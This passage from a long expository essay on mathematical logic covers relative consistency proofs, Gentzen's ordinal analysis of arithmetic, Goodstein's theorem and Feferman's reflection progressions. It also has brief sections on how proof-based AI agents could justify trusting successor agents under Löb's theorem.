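Gödel's next relative consistency proof, published between 1938 and 1940, was about set theory. ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of non-empty sets there is a function that picks one member from each. In 1905 several well-known French analysts wanted to ban some uses of this axiom. Gödel showed that if ZF is consistent, it stays consistent when we add both the axiom of choice and the generalized continuum hypothesis (GCH). GCH states that for any infinite set, no set is larger than it but smaller than the set of all its subsets.

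Gödel worked inside ZF and built a restricted universe in stages, starting with nothing. Each new stage adds every collection that a formula can define from the sets already present, with the formula's quantifiers ranging only over those sets. The stages continue through all the ordinals, and the sets that appear at some stage are the constructible sets. ZF proves that all of its own axioms remain true if "set" means "constructible set". The axiom of choice is then also true, because each constructible set appears at a definite stage by means of a definite formula. This makes it possible to put all the constructible sets in a single order and choose the first member of any set. GCH is true under this reading too, though the proof is longer. If ZF with the axiom of choice and GCH were contradictory, reading "set" as "constructible set" throughout would turn the contradiction into one in ZF.

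Rathjen and Toppel (2019), in *On Relating Theories*, call this kind of translation a relative interpretation. It redefines the basic terms, restricts the quantifiers to some domain, leaves the logical words unchanged and turns every axiom of one theory into a theorem of the other. The translation from PA to HA is not a relative interpretation, because it changes "or" and "there is". The natural numbers are the same in the universe of constructible sets as in the full universe, so adding choice and GCH to ZF doesn't let it prove any new arithmetical sentences.

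In 1963 Paul Cohen proved a result in the other direction, that if ZFC is consistent, so is ZFC with the negation of the continuum hypothesis (the case of GCH for the set of natural numbers). He could not prove this by restricting the universe, so he enlarged it by a method called forcing. He started from a countable model of set theory and added many new sets of natural numbers. Each forcing condition gives finitely much information about them, for example that the third new set contains 7 but not 9. Anything true in the enlarged model follows from some such condition, in a sense definable inside the original model. Cohen could therefore check from inside the original model that the enlarged one satisfies ZFC and has too many sets of natural numbers for the continuum hypothesis to hold.

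Cohen's argument assumes only that ZFC is consistent. If adding the negation of the continuum hypothesis to ZFC led to a contradiction, the contradiction would use only finitely many axioms. ZFC proves that any finite list of its own axioms has a countable model, and enlarging a suitable one would turn that contradiction into a contradiction in ZFC itself. Together with Gödel's result, this means that ZFC, if consistent, neither proves nor refutes the continuum hypothesis.

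### Replacing quantifiers with functions

Gödel lectured on another reduction of arithmetic in 1941 and published it in the journal *Dialectica* in 1958. It reduces HA, and hence PA, to a quantifier-free theory of computable functions. Logicians call this theory T, but we call it "Gödel's function theory" because T already stands for any theory. The theory allows functions on numbers, functions that take those functions as inputs, and so on through every finite level.

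The sentence "for every n there is a prime greater than n" becomes the claim that some function f always gives a prime f(n) greater than n. Gödel's method extracts an explicit definition of such a function from a proof of the sentence in HA, and the function theory proves that f(n) is always a prime greater than n. For an implication between two statements of the form "there is an x such that for all y", the method supplies two functions. One turns an example for the first statement into an example for the second, and the other turns a counterexample to the second into a counterexample to the first. Nested implications need functions that act on other functions, which is why the theory has so many levels.

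The translation leaves 0 = 1 unchanged because it has no quantifiers, so a proof of 0 = 1 in PA would become a proof of 0 = 1 in the function theory. Mackereth (2024) notes in *The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Dialectica Translation* that PRA can verify this. The function theory gets its strength from recursions whose value at each step is a function. One such recursion starts with the function that adds 1 to n, and each step forms a new function that applies the previous one n times to n. Applying the nth function in this series to n gives a function that grows faster than any primitive recursive function.

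### Consistency strength

Logicians use relative consistency proofs to compare theories. Two theories T and S have the same consistency strength if PRA proves Con(T) ↔ Con(S). T is stronger than S if PRA proves Con(T) → Con(S) but not the converse. PA and HA have the same strength, and so do ZF, ZFC, and ZFC with either the continuum hypothesis or its negation.

An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets below it form a model of ZFC. If we add to ZFC the axiom that one exists, the new theory proves Con(ZFC). Unless the new theory is inconsistent, PRA therefore cannot prove that it is consistent if ZFC is. If PRA could prove this, the new theory would prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem no consistent theory of this kind can do.

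Ordering theories by consistency strength indicates the risk a new axiom carries. If ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent when the continuum hypothesis is added, but nobody can give the same assurance for an inaccessible cardinal. The ordering also helps to show that a theory cannot prove a statement. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove any statement that implies Con(ZFC) over ZFC. One can construct artificial theories that are not comparable in this ordering, but the theories people propose for mathematical reasons have mostly turned out to be comparable.

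A theory's consistency strength concerns only its consistency, not whether its theorems are true. The theory that adds ¬Con(PA) to PA, described earlier, has the same strength as PA, because PRA can prove the second incompleteness theorem for PA. But the extended theory proves the false claim that a proof of a contradiction in PA exists, so someone who used it to decide whether a program halts could get wrong answers.

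For this reason Rathjen and Toppel prefer a more demanding relation, proof-theoretic reduction. T reduces to S for a class of sentences if a primitive recursive function turns each proof in T of a sentence in the class into a proof in S of the same sentence, and PRA proves that it does. The class usually includes sentences of the form "for every x there is a y with R(x, y)", where a calculation can decide R. These include claims that a program halts on every input. If everything S proves in the class is true, so is everything T proves in it.

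### Does it help to move the doubt?

A relative consistency proof moves the doubt about T to S without removing it. For example, a critic who distrusts induction on complicated formulas gains no reason to trust PA from its translation into HA, because HA uses such induction too.

In a 1938 lecture, Gödel said that a satisfying consistency proof should reduce a theory either to a proper part of itself or to something more evident. Mackereth comments that incompleteness rules out the first option. That is right if the whole theory proves the part consistent, as PA proves PRA consistent, but it isn't true of every part. For example, the constructible sets can be used to reduce ZFC to ZF, which is a proper part of it. For PA, Gödel pursued the second option, and claimed that constructive systems are more evident than systems with unrestricted existence claims.

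The logician Solomon Feferman developed this idea into a general program. *Hilbert's program relativized; Proof-theoretical and foundational reductions* (Feferman 1988) organizes the results of proof theory by the foundational aims they serve. As Zach explains, a foundational reduction starts with mathematics that rests on one philosophical outlook, such as belief in a completed infinity of sets. One formalizes that mathematics in a theory T and then reduces T to a theory S that a stricter outlook justifies. The reduction must also be acceptable on the stricter outlook. In practice PRA can verify the reduction, so even a finitist can check it.

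Feferman's own example is a system called W, which reduces to PA and in which one can develop much, and perhaps all, of the mathematics that science uses. He used this against the argument that we must believe in sets as we believe in electrons, because science needs set theory. If the scientific uses of sets need no more than PA, science gives little support to belief in uncountable sets. Rathjen and Toppel list another example, the reduction of a strong classical theory of sets of numbers to Per Martin-Löf's constructive type theory. They conclude that almost all theorems of ordinary mathematics of the form "for every x there is a y with R(x, y)" are constructively true.

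The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers still dispute the significance of such reductions. Mackereth argues that Gödel's function theory is no more certain than PA. Almost everybody already believes that PA is consistent, and any constructive system strong enough to prove it will be just as complicated. Gödel never explained why proofs that assert existence without producing an example should be less reliable. Mackereth finds the value of the 1958 result in the constructive meaning it gives to classical statements. Brouwer had complained that a theory can be consistent and still incorrect, and a method for extracting functions from classical proofs does more to answer that complaint than a consistency proof would.

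How well Feferman's reply works therefore depends on the reduction. Reducing W to PA is a clear gain, since many people who doubt that uncountable sets exist have no doubts about the natural numbers. Reducing PA to the function theory adds much less confidence, because few people find functions of every finite level more evident than induction.

### Proof assistants that check themselves

Proof assistants, which are programs that check formal proofs, raise the same problem in practice. Most of them rely on a small core program, the kernel, to accept or reject each step. A user needs the kernel to follow the rules of its logic and the logic to be consistent. One can try to prove both with the proof assistant itself, but if the logic is consistent, Gödel's theorem means that the consistency proof must use an extra assumption or cover only a weaker logic.

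In 2006 John Harrison tried this with HOL Light, a version of HOL whose kernel has about 400 lines of code. Without adding any axioms to HOL Light, he proved the consistency of its logic minus the axiom that an infinite set exists. To prove the consistency of the full logic, he added an axiom that supplies a much larger collection of sets. He worked with a detailed but simplified model of the kernel, which left out the mechanism for introducing definitions. Fallenstein and Kumar's large cardinal assumption for HOL, described earlier, served a similar purpose to Harrison's added axiom.

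In 2020 the MetaCoq project presented a checker for a large part of the language of Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, and proved in Coq that the checker follows the rules. The proof assumes that every well-formed expression reaches a final value after finitely many steps of computation. This assumption implies that the logic is consistent, so Coq could prove it only if Coq were inconsistent. The work was still useful because people had been finding about one critical bug a year in Coq's kernel, and these were mistakes in the program rather than flaws in the underlying logic.

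In his 2019 thesis, Mario Carneiro gave a conventional written proof of relative consistency for Lean, a proof assistant that many mathematicians now use. He showed that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add, for each n, an axiom stating that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. Lean can build models of ZFC with any given finite number of inaccessible cardinals, so assuming the consistency of ZFC with only a fixed finite number of them would not have been enough.

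### What an agent could do with these proofs

Suppose a parent that acts on proofs in S is considering a successor that acts on proofs in T, and that T reduces to S for sentences of the form Safe(a). The parent can prove that if T proves Safe(a), then S proves Safe(a). To conclude that a is safe, it still needs reflection for S, which it cannot have because of Löb's theorem. The reduction gives the parent as much reason to trust the successor as to trust itself, but the parent cannot use this to prove that the successor's actions are safe.

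A parent with a stronger theory that proves reflection for S can approve the successor. The reduction then lets the successor use any theory that reduces to S. For example, if the safety sentences are arithmetical and the parent can prove reflection for ZF, it can let its successor also use the axiom of choice and GCH. The successor may find proofs more easily with these axioms, and they add no false arithmetical theorems if ZF has none. But the successor's theory is still weaker than its parent's, so the descending chain continues.

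The parent could also wait for the successor's proofs in T, convert each one into a proof in S and check it. But conversion can take a lot of computation, because the proof in S may be far longer. Rathjen and Toppel discuss a theory of classes that proves no more about sets than ZFC does, but whose proofs can be so much shorter that no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the difference in length.

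Verifying the successor's proof checker doesn't require the parent to give up any logical strength. The claim that a checker accepts only correct proofs in T is about a program, and T may well be able to prove it even when both agents use T. The parent could then rule out the kind of bugs that people kept finding in Coq, but it would still have no proof in T that what the successor proves is true.

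## What did Gentzen have to assume, and can such assumptions be added without end?

Gerhard Gentzen's consistency proof for PA assumes that every countdown through the ordinals below epsilon-zero ends. PA cannot prove this assumption, but PRA can carry out the rest of the proof.

### Counting down from an ordinal

Consistency proofs in Hilbert's style rewrite a formal proof step by step until only calculations remain, and one has to show that the rewriting always stops. The usual way, as *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (Zach 2026) explains, is to give each formal proof a weight that gets smaller at every step. The simplest weights are whole numbers. A decreasing sequence of them that starts at n has at most n+1 members, so the rewriting must stop. But whole numbers are too simple for Hilbert's method of replacing epsilon terms with numbers, because a better guess for one term can spoil the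 guess for another, and the number of terms still to settle may then rise.

Pairs of numbers allow more freedom than single numbers, because the second number can rise when the first falls. A pair (a, b) is smaller than (c, d) if a is smaller than c, or if a = c and b is smaller than d. Zach uses such pairs to show that a procedure for proving sums like 3 + (10 + 1) = 14 must stop. The first number counts the plus signs, and the second adds up the numerals to the right of a plus sign. The pairs begin (2, 1), (2, 0), (1, 11). The second number rises from 0 to 11 in the third pair, but that pair is still smaller than the one before it because the first number has fallen. The first number can fall only finitely often, and between its falls the second can fall only finitely often.

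Ordinals extend this idea. The ordinal ω comes after all the whole numbers, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on, then ω·2, and later ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The pair (a, b) corresponds to the ordinal ω·a + b. Epsilon-zero is the first ordinal beyond all the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), and so on.

Every ordinal below epsilon-zero has a finite name. *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen 2014) uses the standard one, Cantor normal form. This is a sum of powers of ω with decreasing exponents, each multiplied by a positive whole number, and the exponents are written in the same form. An example is ω^(ω+1) + ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. To compare two names, one finds the first term where they differ and compares the exponents, then the multipliers if the exponents are equal. A computer can do this much as it compares decimal numerals. Because the names are strings of symbols, one can reason about them in PRA without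 assuming that any infinite set exists.

### Gentzen's proof

Gentzen submitted a first version of his consistency proof in August 1935 but withdrew it. In December he wrote to Bernays that the proof was "not satisfactory" and announced another, according to *Lorenzen's proof of consistency for elementary number theory* (2020). The new version, which assigned an ordinal to each formal proof, appeared in 1936, and Gentzen reworked it in 1938.

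*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) introduces the idea through a game. A player faces a finite set of sentences and tries to reach a true numerical statement. An opponent chooses the number when a sentence begins with "for all x", and the player chooses it when a sentence begins with "there is an x". The player has a winning strategy if at least one of the sentences is true. Gentzen's method builds a winning strategy from any PA proof. No winning strategy exists for 0 = 1, so PA does not prove it. The ordinals measure how the game can branch and how long it can last.

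The 1938 version works on the formal proofs themselves. Each line has the form "if all of these formulas hold, then at least one of those does". A line with no formulas on either side is a contradiction, since it states that at least one of no formulas holds. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that D is a PA proof of the empty line.
2. A computable rule assigns D an ordinal below epsilon-zero.
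3. A second computable rule, R, rewrites D as another PA proof of the empty line, R(D).
4. The ordinal of R(D) is smaller than the ordinal of D.
5. Applying R again and again gives D, R(D), R(R(D)) and so on, whose ordinals go down forever.
6. No sequence of ordinals does that, so there is no such D.

Most of the difficulty lies in steps 3 and 4. One kind of rewriting removes an induction. If D uses induction to reach A(5), R replaces the induction with five separate steps, from A(0) to A(1), from A(1) to A(2), and so on. Another kind simplifies cuts. In a cut, a proof establishes a formula, uses it and then drops it, as mathematicians do with a lemma. R replaces a cut on a complicated formula with cuts on simpler ones.

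The rewritten proof may be much longer than the original, but its ordinal is still smaller, because Gentzen assigned an induction a larger ordinal than any finite number of steps that could replace it, just as ω is greater than every whole number. Cuts on more complicated formulas need taller towers of exponents. PA places no limit on how complicated a formula can be, so the assignment needs every tower below epsilon-zero.

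Both rules are primitive recursive, and as Rathjen stresses, finitary reasoning is enough to show that R lowers the ordinal. PRA therefore proves that if no primitive recursive sequence of ordinals below epsilon-zero goes down forever, then PA is consistent. The "if" part is Gentzen's assumption. By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove this assumption unless PA is inconsistent. Joosten (2012) remarks in *Pi^0_1-ordinal analysis beyond first-order arithmetic* that Gentzen thus seems to have isolated exactly the non-finitary part of the consistency proof.

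One can also state the assumption as transfinite induction, which says that if a property holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of every smaller one, then it holds of every ordinal below epsilon-zero. Gentzen needed this only for properties that a calculation can decide. PA, by contrast, has induction for every arithmetical formula, but only along the whole numbers. PRA with Gentzen's assumption proves Con(PA) and has greater consistency strength than PA, but it does not prove everything that PA proves.

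### How far PA can follow

Gentzen showed in 1943 that epsilon-zero is the exact limit of the transfinite induction that PA can prove. *Unprovability in Mathematics* (2021) explains that PA proves transfinite induction up to each ordinal below epsilon-zero.

The proof depends on a trick for turning a short induction into a longer one. A formula A is progressive if it holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ordinals. Gentzen built a new formula from A, the "jump" of A, written A* here. A*(β) means that for every γ, if A holds of every ordinal below γ, then A holds of every ordinal below γ + ω^β.

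1. If A is progressive, so is A*. To see this, suppose that A* holds of everything below β and that A holds of everything below γ. If β is 0, the only new ordinal to deal with is γ itself, and A holds of it because A is progressive. Otherwise, any ordinal below γ + ω^β is also below γ + ω^δ·n, for some δ below β and some whole number n. Applying A*(δ) n times shows that A holds of it.
2. Now suppose that we have induction up to α for A*. Then A* holds of every ordinal below α, and since A* is progressive, it holds of α too.
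3. Taking γ to be 0, we find that A holds of everything below ω^α.

Induction up to α for A* thus gives induction up to ω^α for A. PA has ordinary induction, which reaches ω. One use of the trick reaches ω^ω, two uses reach ω^(ω^ω), and enough uses pass any given ordinal below epsilon-zero. But n uses require ordinary induction for a formula with n jumps, and each jump adds quantifiers. No single formula of arithmetic covers all these cases, so the separate proofs do not combine into one PA proof that reaches epsilon-zero.

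PA can prove that the pattern works for every n. T1, the second theory in the descending chain, can therefore prove Gentzen's assumption in the same way as the general result about the hydra game, if its added axioms cover formulas with a variable.

### A sequence of numbers that must reach zero

In 1944 the logician Reuben Goodstein translated descending sequences of ordinals into a procedure on whole numbers. The procedure starts with a number written in base 2, with any exponents also in base 2. It replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, then writes the result in base 3 in the same way, replaces every 3 with a 4, subtracts 1 again, and continues. Rathjen's example of a change of base starts from 34, which in base 3 is 3³ + 3·2 + 1. Replacing each 3 with a 4 gives 4⁴ + 4·2 + 1, or 265.

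Starting from 3, the sequence is short:

| Base | Number written in that base | Value | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 + 1 | 3 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the base with ω gives the ordinal in the last column. The value stays at 3 for three lines, but the ordinal gets smaller every time. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, because ω replaces both the old base and the new one. Subtracting 1 then makes the ordinal smaller. If no sequence of ordinals below epsilon-zero can decrease forever, the numbers must reach 0.

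The sequence starting from 4 runs 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and so on, and takes more than 2^402,653,211 steps to reach 0. The proof by ordinals shows that the sequence ends, but not how long it takes.

For each particular starting number, PA proves by a finite calculation that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA does not prove this for all starting numbers at once. Rathjen gives a proof that he thinks logicians could have found in the 1940s or 1950s. The proof starts with any primitive recursive sequence of descending ordinals below epsilon-zero and slows the sequence down by inserting extra ordinals, so that the multipliers in the ordinals' names grow no faster than the bases in a Goodstein sequence. Replacing ω in each name with the current base gives a sequence of whole numbers. A Goodstein sequence that starts high enough never falls below these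 numbers, so if it reaches 0, the ordinals must too. This argument can be formalized in PA, so if PA proved Goodstein's theorem for every starting number, it would also prove Gentzen's assumption, and with it Con(PA).

Goodstein almost had such a result. The first draft of his paper claimed that arithmetic could not prove his theorem. Bernays, who refereed the paper, pointed out that PA cannot express the theorem as Goodstein had stated it, because it concerned all descending sequences. Goodstein then removed the claim. According to Rathjen, he could have kept it by restricting the theorem to primitive recursive sequences, the only ones Gentzen's proof uses.

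### What a theory's ordinal measures

Logicians call epsilon-zero the proof-theoretic ordinal of PA. The proof-theoretic ordinal of a theory T marks how far T can prove transfinite induction, and a proof of Con(T) needs induction up to that ordinal in addition to a weak base. The ordinal of PRA is ω^ω, which is smaller than epsilon-zero. The theory ATR0, which can construct sets of numbers in stages along any well-ordering, has a much larger ordinal called Γ0 (gamma-zero).

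Finding this ordinal also shows which programs T can prove to halt on every input. *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science* (2024) notes that an extension of Gentzen's procedure applies to theorems of the form "for every x there is a y with A(x, y)", where A has no unbounded quantifiers. In 1952 Kreisel showed that the functions PA can prove to have a value for every input are exactly those that a program can compute by recursion along some ordinal below epsilon-zero. The number of steps in a Goodstein sequence, as a function of its starting number, grows too fast to be one of them.

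A theory's ordinal has to be defined carefully, because one can describe an ordering in a misleading way. For example, suppose we put the whole numbers in their usual order, except that if some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, we reverse the order from that number onwards. A computer can compare any two numbers in this ordering. If PA is consistent, the reversal never happens and the ordering is 0, 1, 2 and so on. If PA were inconsistent, the ordering would contain an infinite descent. A proof that there is no infinite descent is therefore a proof of Con(PA), even though the ordering is only as long as ω.

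The Cantor normal form notation for epsilon-zero hides no such information about PA. Logicians can usually recognize a natural system of names, but nobody has a general definition of "natural". *Unprovability in Mathematics* advises against making too much of this, since particular applications, such as showing that PA cannot prove a certain theorem, do not need a general definition. But the same trick matters when people try to extend theories step by step along ordinals.

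### Is the induction finitary?

A finitary proof of Gentzen's assumption would have given Hilbert what he wanted for PA. Simpson (1998), in *A Precise Explication of Hilbert's Program*, rules out such a proof. He accepts Tait's view that finitary reasoning is exactly PRA, and writes that Gentzen's transfinite ordinals are "by no stretch of the imagination" finitistic. He makes the same objection to Gödel's function theory and Feferman's program. In his view, Hilbert chose finitary reasoning because it has a clear physical meaning and all scientific thought depends on it, and these later methods, however ingenious, lack that status.

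Hilbert was more flexible. *Finitism Revisited* (Arana 2026) quotes a 1934 passage in which he dismissed the opinion that Gödel had made his proof theory infeasible. He wrote that Gödel's result showed only that more advanced consistency proofs must use the finitist standpoint in a "sharper" manner. Bernays added a paragraph to an article already in print in 1935, reporting that Gentzen's first proof met "the fundamental demands of the finite standpoint". Gentzen tentatively agreed. Bernays and Hilbert later explained that they had introduced the word "finitistic" as a guideline and had never drawn a precise boundary.

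Ackermann's 1924 dissertation makes it hard now to draw a line between the induction a finitist can accept and the induction Gentzen used. The dissertation used transfinite induction up to ω^(ω^ω), and *The Practice of Finitism* concludes that this was considered acceptable from the finitist standpoint. Anyone who accepts Ackermann's induction but not Gentzen's has to explain where the boundary lies and why. Gentzen's 1943 theorem offers one answer, since PA can prove Ackermann's induction but not Gentzen's. The theorem doesn't settle whether that mathematical boundary has any philosophical significance.

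The Japanese logician Gaisi Takeuti tried to justify the induction in concrete terms. Darnell and Thomas-Bolduc, in *Takeuti's Well-Ordering Proof*, reconstruct part of his argument, which uses methods he called eliminators. An eliminator turns a descending sequence of ordinals into a simpler one, and if the simpler sequence is finite, so is the original.

The first eliminator deals with ordinals of the form ω·a + k, among others. For example, a decreasing sequence might begin ω·2 + 5, ω·2 + 1, ω + 1000, ω + 3, 12. Removing the whole number at the end of each ordinal and deleting repetitions leaves ω·2, ω, 0. The multiples of ω in this shorter sequence are 2, 1, 0, which are decreasing whole numbers, so it must end. While the first part of an ordinal stays the same, the whole number at its end must decrease, so each such stretch of the original sequence is also finite, and the whole sequence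 must end. Takeuti then used further eliminators to work up to epsilon-zero.

Darnell and Thomas-Bolduc find that Takeuti's proof needs a small repair. Whether the repaired proof is finitist depends on whether a finitist may use nested inductions and recursions. They conclude that it is acceptable on what Takeuti called the "Hilbert-Gentzen finitist standpoint", but not on every definition of finitism. They also argue that anyone who accepts epsilon-zero needs a reason not to go on to Γ0. One reason they suggest is that a given construction has to be repeated only ω times to reach epsilon-zero, but more than ω times to reach the next ordinal of that kind.

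If PA is consistent, Takeuti's argument for all the ordinals together cannot be carried out in PA. Anyone who calls it finitary therefore has to reject even Kreisel's broad account of finitary reasoning, which extends only as far as PA. The argument also goes beyond every method that counted as finitary before 1931, so Simpson seems right about Hilbert's original program. Takeuti did not claim to be carrying out that program unchanged. Arana reports in *Takeuti finitism* that Takeuti wrote in 1975 that Gödel's theorem had "changed the meaning of Hilbert's program completely".

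His argument may still give people a reason to trust PA. Gentzen's assumption is about sequences that a computer can generate, while PA's induction covers formulas with any number of quantifiers over all the numbers. A critic who distrusts such formulas, but is convinced by the eliminators that every countdown ends, gains more from Gentzen's proof than someone who never doubted PA's induction.

### Adding assumptions along the ordinals

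If PA plus a new assumption proves Con(PA), we can look for a further assumption that proves the larger theory consistent, and so on. Alan Turing studied such sequences of theories in 1939. One example is the series T0, T1, T2, ..., Tω from the descending chain. Another kind of sequence adds only a consistency statement at each stage.

Writing down Con(T) requires a program that lists T's axioms, because the sentence refers to proofs from those axioms. At the infinite stages, this program depends on a notation, which is a computable description of the ordinal the sequence has reached. Two notations for the same ordinal can lead to theories that prove different sentences.

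Turing proved that for every true sentence P of the form "R(n) holds for every n", where a calculation can decide R, some notation for ω+1 leads to a theory that proves P. One version of this result uses consistency statements.

1. Write a program that lists the axioms of a theory U. It first lists the axioms of PA. Then, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, it checks R(n). As long as R(n) holds, it adds the axioms of the nth theory in the sequence.
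2. If R(n) ever fails, the program adds the axiom Con(U) instead. The program can refer to U by the method that lets Gödel's sentence refer to itself.
3. Since P is true, R(n) never fails, and U is just the combination of all the finite stages. It is a legitimate theory for stage ω.
4. PA proves that if P were false, U would have Con(U) as an axiom. U would then prove its own consistency and, by Gödel's second theorem, would be inconsistent.
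5. So PA proves Con(U) → P.
6. The theory for stage ω+1 is U with Con(U) added. It proves P.

If Goldbach's conjecture is true, this construction gives a theory at stage ω+1 that proves it. But before relying on the proof, we would have to know that step 3 is right, that U is the combination of the finite stages and not an inconsistent theory, and we can't know that without knowing that Goldbach's conjecture is true. All the mathematical work is in recognizing the right notation, and the stages of the sequence contribute nothing to it.

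Turing conjectured that local reflection, which has an axiom □P → P for each sentence P, would eventually yield every true arithmetical sentence, not only universal equations. Feferman refuted this in 1962, but showed that the conjecture holds for uniform reflection, whose axioms have the form "for every number n, if T proves A(n), then A(n)". Every true arithmetical sentence becomes provable by stage ω^(ω^(ω+1)), again with a suitable notation for each one.

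Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a simpler proof in three steps. For any arithmetical sentence P, they first construct a computable ordering that has no infinite descent exactly when P is true. They begin with a tree whose branches are attempts to refute P. A complete refutation would be an infinite branch, and they order the points so that such a branch would become an infinite descent. Next, they show that PA with transfinite induction along this ordering proves P. Finally, they use Löb's theorem to show that uniform reflection, iterated along the ordering and then once more, proves the induction that the second step needs. Here, too, one has to know that P is true before knowing that the ordering has no infinite descent.

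Their method also gives exact bounds. If P begins with "for all" and has 2n+1 alternating blocks of quantifiers, an ordering of length ω^n + 1 is enough. For each n, some true sentence with 2n blocks requires an ordering longer than ω^n. Every arithmetical truth thus appears before stage ω^ω, well below epsilon-zero.

Pakhomov and colleagues treat this as a negative result. The first ordinal at which a sentence becomes provable can't be used to measure its difficulty, because misleading notations make that ordinal far too small. With natural notations such as Cantor normal forms, the number of iterations does reflect a theory's strength. For example, adding uniform reflection once to PA, whose ordinal is epsilon-zero, gives a theory whose ordinal is the next solution of ω^α = α.

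Feferman also proved that one can choose notations consistently, so that a single path through them leads to every arithmetical truth. But according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), no such path has a definition of the form "there is a set of numbers such that ...", followed by an arithmetical condition, so no program can follow one. Feferman emphasized that results of this kind explain little about how anyone could come to know these truths.

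So one can add assumptions without end, but a machine cannot use this to get around Gödel's theorems. If a program generates all the theories that the machine will ever accept, it also generates all their axioms. Together, these axioms form another formal theory, which, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. To go further, the machine would have to accept a new notation on grounds that its program did not already contain.

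### Agents that ration their trust

In the descending chain, every agent knows how many hand-overs remain, and its successor has one fewer. In parametric polymorphism, which Fallenstein devised and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe in their 2013 draft, there is still a count, but the agents don't know it. All of them use the same theory, Tκ, which is PA with a name κ for some whole number. Tκ does not determine which number κ is. For each formula A, it has an axiom stating that if κ is greater than 0 and Tκ proves A(κ), then A(κ−1).

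Löb's theorem does not make this axiom useless, because the axiom's conclusion is about κ−1 and not κ. If A doesn't mention κ, the axiom gives ordinary reflection, but only if κ is greater than 0, which Tκ cannot prove. If Tκ had κ > 0 as an axiom, it would prove □A → A for every sentence A of arithmetic and therefore, by Löb's theorem, every such sentence.

The agents' goal is to keep the world safe for κ steps. An agent acts only if it can prove in Tκ that its action achieves this goal, and otherwise shuts down safely. Suppose it is considering a successor that follows the same rule.

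1. The parent proves from the successor's program that if the successor acts, then Tκ proves that its action keeps the world safe for the following κ steps.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the axiom lets the parent conclude that the successor's action keeps the world safe for the following κ−1 steps.
3. The parent checks that the step it takes itself, building the successor, is safe. That makes κ safe steps in all.
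4. If κ is 0, there are no steps to keep safe, and the goal is met anyway.

The parent has now proved that building the successor achieves the goal. The successor also uses Tκ, so it can approve its own successor in the same way, and no successor has a weaker theory than its parent.

If PA's axioms are true, the designers can show from outside Tκ that it proves only true things for every number κ. If κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect, because each begins "if κ is greater than 0". If κ is 1, they state that whatever Tκ proves is true when κ is 0, which we have just shown. The same reasoning covers κ = 2, and so on. The agents' proofs that the world is safe for κ steps therefore hold for every number κ, and the world stays safe as long as the line continues. PA cannot prove that Tκ is consistent, since Tκ contains PA. As with Gentzen's proof, people who rely on the system need an assumption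 from outside it.

Each agent accepts that its successors may become unreliable after κ steps, but builds them anyway because its goal doesn't extend that far. This works for goals that can be divided into separate steps, such as never letting a reactor overheat, but much less well for a goal such as getting somebody to press a button eventually. An agent cannot prove that a successor will press the button later, because it cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, and if κ is 0 it has no grounds for trusting the successor's proofs. Designs that remove this restriction risk the procrastination paradox, in which each agent leaves the button to its successor and nobody ever presses it.

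Parametric polymorphism thus preserves the strength of the theory but limits which goals the agents can have. It has not resolved the problem to the satisfaction of people who work on tiling. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write that the work on agents that act on proofs "faced serious obstacles due to Löb's Theorem", and they turn instead to agents that maximize expected utility.

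One later online proposal tried to extend κ to ordinals so that agents could prove that their line of successors would never end. It started from a variant in which an agent can ask a black box whether κ is greater than a given number. The box always answers yes, but the agents believe that κ is an ordinary whole number, so they expect the line to end at some point. If κ could be an ordinal, an agent that knew κ was at least ω would know that the line was infinite. With ω+1, its successor would know this too, and with ω·2, every later agent would.

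A commenter objected that ordinals cannot go down forever, so the line would still be finite. The author replied that the agents' ordinals did not go down, because the black box adjusted its answers after each step. But the author later reported an error in the main proof, which at one point replaced κ with κ−1. An ordinal such as ω has no immediate predecessor, so the agents could not be sure that κ−1 existed. The author withdrew the ordinal version and kept the earlier one, where the step is sound because every whole number above 0 has a predecessor.

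## Can a theory prove its own consistency in some other sense?

Gentzen proved Con(PA) using an assumption that PA lacks. Other logicians have looked for consistency proofs that need no outside assumption. They accept Gödel's theorem but change the sentence that expresses consistency, the theory that proves it, or the form a proof may take.

### Rosser's consistency sentence

Rosser used a special notion of proof when he improved the first incompleteness theorem in 1936. A number p codes a Rosser proof of P if p codes an ordinary proof of P and no smaller number codes an ordinary proof of ¬P. A theory is Rosser-consistent if it has no Rosser proof of 0 = 1.

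PA proves that it is Rosser-consistent. Some number k codes an ordinary PA proof that 0 ≠ 1, so a Rosser proof of 0 = 1 would need a code smaller than k. If PA is consistent, none of the numbers below k codes a proof of 0 = 1, and PA can prove this for each number in turn.

The check stops at k, so it doesn't cover longer proofs. In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, Heck (2019) points out that even a very weak arithmetic without induction proves the Rosser consistency of every consistent theory. It also proves the Rosser consistency of many inconsistent theories, namely those whose first proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes before their first proof of 0 = 1.

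*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) describes a cruder trick. Call a sentence "provable*" if PA proves it and it is not 0 = 1. PA easily proves that 0 = 1 is not provable*. But PA cannot prove that provability* obeys the second of the three conditions on □, which says that if P and P → Q are provable, so is Q. If it could, PA could also prove that if PA is inconsistent, then 0 = 0 and "if 0 = 0, then 0 = 1" are both provable*, and therefore so is 0 = 1. Since PA proves that 0 = 1 is not provable*, it would then prove its own consistency.

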